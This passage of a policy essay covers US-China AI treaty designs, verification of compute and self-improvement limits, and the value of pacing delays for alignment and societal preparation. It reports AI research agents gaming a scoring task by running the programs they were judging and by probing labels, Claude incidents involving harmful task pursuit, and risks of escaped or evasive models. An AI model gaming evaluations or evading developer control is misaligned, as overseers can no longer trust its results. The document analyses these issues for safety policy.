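Another difficulty is that China could break a ban the day after receiving the chips, and the United States could not take them back. Delivering the chips in instalments would help, but the penalty for cheating would shrink as the deal went on. Suppose the United States promises a million chips in ten lots of 100,000 and releases each lot after a clean inspection. If inspectors caught China cheating after the third lot, China would lose the remaining 700,000 chips, but if they caught it after the ninth, it would lose only 100,000.

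American leverage may also shrink. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China is determined to build its own chip supply chain and has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's chips, with foreign products filling the gaps. The more chips China can make, the less it will give up for imported ones. AI Frontiers describes a policy that would use less of the leverage at once, in which the United States would keep a fixed advantage by pegging the quality of its chip exports to the performance of China's own chips. This might suit exporters, but it offers China no path to parity, so it would not address LawAI's point.

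The two governments would also have to negotiate over chips. Their new Board of Trade appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out advanced chips and export controls, according to *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that safety talks must be kept separate from the rest of the economic contest, because existential risks should not be used as leverage. But that would keep chips out of the talks, and chips are what China most wants from the United States in AI.

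LawAI takes its precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each sought a permanent lead in nuclear weapons, then negotiated treaties that left them with roughly equal numbers and the power to destroy each other. Both could accept this because neither had to fear domination. Parity in AI would be harder to maintain than parity in missiles, which inspectors could count. Two countries with equal numbers of chips could still drift far apart if one found better algorithms, and AI can help design better AI. The Soviet Union had also reached parity on its own before it signed, whereas the United States would have to help China get there. The precedent doesn't appeal to everyone in Beijing, either. A Chinese counterpart replied "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" when Beall described how long the superpowers had taken to build nuclear coordination.

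### Plan A and a treaty to halt

The AI Futures Project proposes a more elaborate plan than LawAI's trade. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary on an online forum, sets out the main provisions of a proposed agreement. Both countries would prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion driven by automated research, so that AI advanced at closer to its historical pace. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while those serving customers could stay private. Several companies in several countries could reach similar capabilities, so that no single project gained an overwhelming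 lead. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had built since signing, for instance with kill switches under its control.

The kill switches address the weakness in a deal based on instalments, because a country that cheated at the end could still lose everything it had gained. They are also dangerous. During a crisis over Taiwan, either government could threaten to switch off data centres that the other's economy depended on. Hackers or an escaped model might also trigger the switches.

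Plan A would slow AI development without freezing it. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news digest, capabilities would grow rapidly in the early 2030s. Developers would then pause in the mid-2030s, with models as capable as human geniuses, to do alignment research before deploying millions of such models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the core of the plan an arms control deal, which would let each country take the time it needs to make its systems safe without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

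Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan skips the hardest part of the bargaining. It attracts China by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Both points apply equally to LawAI's trade, and the second applies to Amodei's offer, so all three designs still face the conflict over who would be ahead.

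*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further than any of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted it in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. It would therefore stop the self-improvement loop whether people or AI agents did the research.

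MIRI acknowledges that the treaty would give up useful capabilities and the American lead, create some openings for authoritarian abuse, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. It thinks that racing to superintelligence would be worse. A government that agreed with MIRI about the danger might well sign, but one that put the risk of disaster at 1% would probably consider these drawbacks too great.

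| | Amodei | LawAI | Plan A | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on RSI | Speed limit, with a joint pause if necessary | Ban | No rapid explosion from automated research | Ban on research towards superintelligence |
| Chips | Export controls on China | Equal access for China | Tracking in both countries | Tracking and limits on use |
| American lead | Kept | Exchanged for parity | Shared with several countries | Given up |

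### What inspectors could check

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political chances of an agreement can depend on whether each side can tell that the other is complying. They expect severe political difficulty with detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive fields such as weapons. Bessent's claim about military decisions concerns that field. Data centres are easier to inspect because they are large, stay in one place and use a lot of electricity.

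| What to verify | How inspectors could do it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip locations | Count chips at the few factories that make them, then check where they are | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Large training runs | Compare power use and records with declared runs, and repeat samples of the work | Runs below the threshold or spread over several sites |
| Data-centre use | Check whether chips are serving customers, training models or running research agents | Research disguised as work for customers |
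| Research activity | Read logs, interview staff and examine what AI agents are doing | Ideas that researchers test on a few chips or pass on in conversation |

Measuring signal delay helps with the first row. If a server in Beijing sends a message to a chip and receives the reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be less than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A secure chip could sign its reply so that another machine could not answer in its place.

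Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips by keeping them at audited sites. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about ten days. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, a hidden project using those chips would move at about an eighth of the pace that all the chips could support. Open research would stay ahead, at more than a quarter of that pace, because Plan A stretches about four years of progress over fourteen. However, the hidden project could add its own discoveries to everything the open projects published, so transparency would make cheating more productive as well as easier to notice.

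RSI is harder to police than the size of training runs because much of the improvement can come from better algorithms on chips a country already has. A treaty that capped the size of each run would have the same gap as California's threshold, because the experiments that lead to better algorithms could be small. A test on 500 H100 chips lasting ten days would use about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, a sixtieth of a 10^25 limit, so inspectors who looked only for large runs would miss it. The resulting improvement might be a few lines of code that a researcher could memorise.

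A fast loop of AI self-improvement would be much harder to hide than a single discovery. If a company ran 50,000 research agents and each kept one chip busy, it would need a data centre drawing about 70 megawatts. Inspectors could find the building and ask what the chips were doing. Like domestic auditors, they would have to tell research agents from agents that write software for customers, but they might also face a government that was helping to conceal the research. Inspectors enforcing an international limit could still detect an intelligence explosion, which is the greater danger, more reliably than slow improvement by a small team.

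A rule based on the age of models could make the inspectors' work easier. Each developer would register a digital fingerprint of every finished model, a short code calculated from the model's internal numbers. Chips used for AI research would then be allowed to run only models registered at least 60 days earlier. Inspectors would compare fingerprints without needing to learn how the models worked. If a developer altered a new model slightly to disguise it, its fingerprint would match nothing on the list and it would not be allowed to run on those chips. The AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month rule could work the same way. The method would fail on chips the inspectors did not know about.

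The more a country could gain by cheating, the more reliable inspections need to be. By the formula for waiting periods, a country that secretly ignored a 60-day wait would gain 10 to 30 days with each new model. If it secretly ignored MIRI's halt, it could build superintelligence while everyone else had stopped. Governments might accept imperfect inspections for a short wait, but before agreeing to a halt they would want to be nearly certain that cheating would be caught.

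The two countries also have little time to develop verification tools. Plan A allows one to two years for this, and assumes it would take about ten years before someone could build computing power that nobody can track. But the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, and a two-year effort that began now would end after that. *Verification for International AI Governance* also recommends starting early because research done now would make later inspections cheaper and less intrusive.

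### Would China agree, and would it comply?

In CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia accepts that China has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but doubts that it would make robust commitments or keep them. On the Chinese side, Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

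Chinese officials also worry about different things. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that in the essay Chen worries most that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, then about cyberattacks, and does not mention human extinction. A government with those priorities would sooner restrict what people do with AI than how fast companies improve it. China's domestic rules have the same emphasis.

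The same essay can also be read more hopefully. Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* highlights Chen's call for a "comprehensive security barrier" and argues that both countries have reasons to want stronger governance. The Communist Party values control highly, and a model that evades its developer would threaten that control regardless of where the model was built. Thorbecke has since written, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. These points make it credible that China wants to prevent escapes, but they don't show that it would accept slower AI development to do so.

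China's position in the race may matter more than its official statements. If AI advances twice as fast, a six-month lead contains twice as much progress, so China would fall further behind in capability even if it stayed six months behind. Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to want a limit if they believed that this gap could become permanent. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of Plan A concedes that this argument is much weaker if China catches up, or fails to see that being a few months behind could be fatal. If China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The best time for a deal may be when neither government is confident of winning, and export controls that work too well could delay it.

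China has its own reasons to doubt American promises. Within a year the United States allowed chip sales, failed to deliver the chips and tightened the rules again, so Beijing could hardly rely on a promise of equal access that a later president might withdraw. Trump also has no clear power to make American companies obey a limit on the pace of AI development. Even if he signed an agreement, the San Francisco company could lawfully continue its self-improvement loop until Congress passed something like the SAFE AI Act. China's government can put pressure on its companies far more easily, and its negotiators might reasonably ask to see the American law first.

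Some analysts would accept cooperation that stops short of a limit. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety cooperation even if it neither trusts China nor slows down. Thorbecke wants each government to learn enough about the other's fears and precautions that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. For RSI, the two governments could begin by exchanging figures on how much AI research their companies have automated and how long those companies wait before using each new model in that research. These figures would reveal little about how to build a better model, and exchanging them would give both governments a first test of whether they could verify each other's reports.

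## Whether extra time would help alignment research and society

Every limit proposed so far, from Anthropic's 14 days to MIRI's halt, would gain time, and the value of that time depends on how people use it. In a few weeks, a company can repair its monitoring or search its records for hidden incidents. A few months would probably help alignment researchers if they can use the newest models while capability research is paused. Building medical stockpiles, setting up programs for displaced workers and passing new laws usually take a year or more, which is longer than any of the proposed waiting periods.

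### Why a month is worth more than in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei thinks such a pause made little sense then because nobody had a good plan for using the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

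Researchers can study how today's models misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents with Claude partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Researchers can recreate the conditions of an incident, change one part of the training and see whether the fault disappears.

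Amodei's argument is convincing about alignment research but not about other uses of the time. During a pause in 2023, companies could have secured their models against theft and legislators could have written laws. The argument also seems to justify putting off a pause forever, since researchers will learn even more from next year's models. Extra time would be most useful just before the first model that people could not correct, but nobody knows when that will be.

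### Using a new model for safety work during a wait

A rule that stops only capability research helps alignment research more than one that bars all use of a new model. Suppose the San Francisco company's model M1 doubles the speed of both safety research and capability research. The table shows how much of each the company does in the 90 days after finishing M1, measured in days of work at the pace before M1.

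| Rule for the first 90 days | Safety work | Capability work | Safety work per day of capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 180 | 180 | 1 |
| Nobody may use M1 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| M1 may do safety work only | 180 | 90 | 2 |
| All capability research stops, M1 does safety work | 180 | 0 | No limit |

Shelving M1 delays its successor but leaves alignment research as far behind capabilities as before. Under a waiting period like Anthropic's, the company does twice as much safety work for each day of capability work. Stopping all capability research would help alignment even more, but it would cost the company far more.

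M1 may well speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability researchers can usually score their results automatically. Even if M1 made safety work only 1.2 times as fast, the wait would still double the ratio, from 0.6 without a limit to 1.2. A more serious problem is that M1 is also the company's least-tested model. If it had a hidden flaw, it might write safety tests that missed the flaw, so staff would have to check its work, for example with the older model.

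### How good is AI at alignment research?

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which Anthropic's models closed 97% of a gap and two human researchers closed 23%. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, mistakenly describe these percentages as performance improvements.

The task was a small version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. A weak model plays the teacher and labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers look for a training method that lets the student outperform its teacher. In the main test, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the "performance gap recovered":

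(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60, and the student would score 80 if it learned from correct labels. A result of 0.23 then means the student scores 64.6, and 0.97 means it scores 79.4.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others on a forum. Their best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

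The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They started with the humans' code and worked 800 hours, about seven times as many as two people would in a week of eight-hour days. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which made it easier to fit a method to the test.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that some agents cheated. On a coding task, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the right answers. Others found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, but they caught and disqualified the entries.

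The methods did not always work outside the original test. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse at coding. The researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, and found no significant improvement. Anthropic says this was the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say they tried a different one, which had scored 0.78 in the original test. The best method may therefore still be untested at that scale.

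Anthropic deliberately chose a problem that a computer could score. Most alignment problems are "fuzzier", in its word, and no computer can reliably score a model's honesty. If AI agents can produce ideas with little effort, people will have to spend more of their time designing tests that the agents cannot game. The experiment shows that a few months with a strong model could yield many more experiments, but it is much weaker evidence that those experiments would solve alignment.

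AI has also helped to search for past misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of model activity. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them all. At five minutes per record, this would have taken one person nearly 400 working years. Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Such searches still need checking, because an earlier, narrower search with an AI agent had missed some relevant records, including those of the fourth incident. Anthropic published the assessment on 9 September, less than six weeks after it disclosed the first three incidents, so even a short delay can be long enough for useful safety work.

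### What Anthropic has done with its delay

When Anthropic announced its six-week delay to pretraining, it also gave two figures, neither of which measures the delay's results. Constantin reports that more than 100 people are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, including several of the most senior leaders in capability research. Dozens had already moved in the preceding months. Anthropic has also repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own computer systems. It made those repairs before announcing the delay, so they show what its security staff can do but not what the extra six weeks produced. The total also doesn't indicate how serious the flaws were.

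The transfer of staff may matter more than the delay. A hundred people do about 12 person-years of work in six weeks, but 100 person-years every year if they stay in their new jobs. The transfer also takes some of the most experienced people out of capability research.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) gives two clearer examples of delays with a purpose. Anthropic has paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improve, and it restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In both cases, the company had identified what it needed to fix before going ahead, although it decides for itself whether the fixes are adequate.

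### Will today's findings apply to stronger models?

A safety method that works on one model may fail on the next, as the test on Sonnet 4 suggests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he considers even the high standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate" in a race to superintelligence.

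Researchers can reduce the problem by testing their methods one generation ahead. If a way of detecting deception works on M0, they can try it on M1 during the wait before M1 helps to build M2. Anthropic's 14 days might be enough to repeat an existing test, but probably not to invent a new one. This approach works best when each model is only slightly better than the last. It would not catch a dangerous ability that first appeared in M2.

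If Lifland is right that making the risk very small will take many years, a three-month delay is useful only as part of a much longer one.

### The jump when a limit ends

When a limit on training ends, the progress it held back can arrive all at once. Suppose a company normally finishes a model every three months, each ten points better than the last. It then halts all training for six months but keeps buying chips and improving its methods. If the halt doesn't slow the company in any other way, its first model afterwards will be 30 points better than the last one and will arrive when the company would have reached that level without the halt. Researchers will have gained no time and will have lost the chance to study the two models that would have come in between.

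Lifland's modelling suggests that AI development can make up nearly all the time lost to a partial pause. The median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By contrast, a 14-day wait after every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a short wait after every new model gains more time than a longer interruption to one part of the work.

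Regulators could prevent much of the jump in capabilities after a halt. A cap on the computing power used for capability research would slow the accumulation of ideas as well as the training runs. When the halt ended, the regulator could limit progress to ten points every three months instead of allowing 30 at once. The SAFE AI Act would permit such limits. A waiting period carries less risk of a large jump than a halt, because training continues and researchers still see each model.

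### Less careful developers and open-weight models

If careful developers slow down, others may catch up, including those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Defenders could also lose part of their head start. Suppose a frontier company finishes a model on 1 March that is excellent at finding software flaws, and an equally good open-weight model appears on 1 September. Defenders have six months to fix the flaws. If a limit delays the frontier model by two months but does not affect the open-weight developer, defenders have only four months.

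Followers learn partly from the leaders' models, so a delay by the leaders would slow them too and lessen this effect. A company could also give a new model to defenders on the first day of a waiting period, since the wait covers only capability research. A law that applied to every large developer would deal with careless rivals at home, but not those in China. The objection is therefore strongest against a long delay by a single company. A 14-day wait is probably too short to change who leads.

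### Medical and economic benefits

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which implies that any delay would lead to deaths AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about six million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce that chance by about 0.4 points.

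A year of delay could therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk even slightly. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) objects to giving everyone who may ever exist the same moral weight as people alive today, because this can justify almost any precaution. The calculation above avoids this objection because it counts only people alive today, but it still depends on a change in probability that nobody can measure. A delay could also increase the risk if it put careless developers ahead.

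Other obstacles often hold up medical benefits for longer than a short delay to AI would. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation in the United States or Europe. A three-month delay to AI adds about 3% to that. If regulators saved a year by accepting AI predictions in place of some animal tests, patients would gain four times as much time as they lost to the delay.

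### Could companies waste the time?

A company could obey a 90-day wait without doing any additional safety work, and it might benefit commercially from the delay. Thompson believes concern about safety motivates the calls for pacing, but argues that slower progress would also ease several business problems that rapid improvement has created for the leading companies. He would rather rely on people to solve problems as they arise.

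A delay could end when the safety work is done instead of on a fixed date. CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to a cap on research compute but more enthusiastic about blocking new models until their safeguards are ready, because a company would then have to make its models safer to proceed. Lifland prefers the cap, at least for now. Nobody can yet measure risk well enough to avoid disputes about when a model is safe, whereas an auditor can count chips. A delay could also have a fixed minimum length and be extended if the new model fails an agreed test. A company could still waste a 90-day minimum, but it would then probably face a longer delay.

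### Targeted pacing and independent verification

Fist and Khan want the government to prepare for pacing now, but to use it only if the risks of automated research become serious. Pacing would then restrict only the research activities most likely to cause severe harm, above thresholds set in advance. The government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power from those activities into two kinds of work:

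- spreading the benefits of existing AI, for instance through scientific tools like AlphaFold;
- making further automation safer, either by improving the models or by strengthening defences such as software security.

They think that innovation as a whole need not slow down, and that thresholds could help people who disagree about the future reach a compromise. People who expect automated research to stall give up little by accepting a limit that they don't expect any company to reach. They worry that without preparation, a frightened public would demand something worse, such as the proposed ban on new data centres.

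This answers much of the concern about lost benefits and wasted time. But Fist and Khan do not say where the thresholds should be, and AI development may reach them before anyone has worked that out. One of their seven goals, extending America's lead in AI to gain time for managing the risks, is also in tension with the others. As one reader pointed out, extending the lead could mean speeding up the research that they might later want to limit.

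Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, is more sceptical of government rules. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written before the summer's incidents, he opposes binding safety standards for now because he doubts that officials could write good ones. He also expects more advanced AI to make better standards possible. In the meantime, he wants independent private organisations, overseen by the federal government, to check whether companies follow the safety practices they claim to.

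Ball models these checks on financial audits, which he estimates cost listed companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. At that rate, the San Francisco company would pay under $2 million a year. He warns that the industry could capture the verifiers, the checks could become a formality, and high costs could keep out new companies. Ball discloses a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, which could benefit from such checks.

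Verification could show whether a company was using its time well, but unlike a pause, it would not gain any time. Under Ball's plan, verifiers might discover that M1 was dangerous but have no power to keep it from working on M2. His case for waiting to write standards also depends on how fast AI improves. He considers it possible that superintelligence would follow within months of serious automation, which would leave very little time to write standards. Pacing would make his approach safer by giving the verifiers' findings time to influence what companies do next.

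### What society could finish in two weeks, three months or two years

Alignment researchers can benefit from each new model straight away, but the rest of society also needs time to build factories, approve budgets and hold votes. The table gives rough estimates of the time needed, based on how long similar work has taken.

| | Two weeks | Three months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber defence** | Urgent repairs by organisations with security staff | Repairs to well-maintained open-source software | Replacement of many old systems that nobody can repair |
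| **Biosecurity** | Stricter filters on AI models | Orders for protective equipment, and wider checks on DNA orders | Large stockpiles and better air filtering in important buildings |
| **Labour policy** | A decision on what to measure | First results from new survey questions | Working schemes for wage insurance and retraining |
| **Lawmaking** | Hearings and emergency orders | A narrow law, if there is a crisis | A broad law and perhaps an agency to enforce it |

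Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days after every model would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Proposals like Amodei's would therefore make the work in the first two columns feasible, but not most of that in the last.

**Cyber defence** can improve fastest, because AI can find a flaw and suggest a repair before attackers have an equally good model. People still have to test and install the repair. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosure programme found 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and has confirmed repairs for 629 of them, about 12%. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give open-source maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details. A two-week delay is about half as long as that period, and a three-month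 delay is about three times as long. Hospitals and factories that rely on equipment too old to repair may need years to replace it.

**Biosecurity** takes longer. Fist and Khan point out that defenders can find and fix software flaws in advance, but that doing the same for biological threats would be much harder. Even the software part of biosecurity can be slow. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the company's goal of building a better method for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. This took seven and a half months, from 19 February to 6 October, and was finished almost three months early. In three months, suppliers of custom DNA could extend their checks for dangerous sequences, and governments could order masks, though factories would need longer to fill large orders. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the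 publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and nobody can make a vaccine for a virus that does not yet exist. A two-year delay would be worth much more here than eight separate three-month delays, because the largest projects cannot start and stop with each new model.

**Labour policy** has to begin with better information about who is losing work to AI. Amodei recommends that governments collect it, and suggests wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and grants for training. If the demand for labour falls permanently, he expects many people to need long-term income support. Governments can act quickly in an emergency. In 2020 the United States began lending to small businesses a week after the president signed the law, and forgave the loans of those that kept their staff. But much of the money went to businesses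 that would have kept them anyway. A scheme that targeted lasting job losses more accurately would probably take most of the two years to design, pass and introduce.

**Lawmaking** is often the slowest, and the other three partly depend on it. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. In June, Amodei worried that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology, and a delay of three and a half to five months would close less than half of that gap. Congress could make better use of a short delay by creating the regulator and its emergency powers first. The regulator could then write and test detailed standards during the first waiting periods, instead of starting after the most dangerous models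 had arrived.
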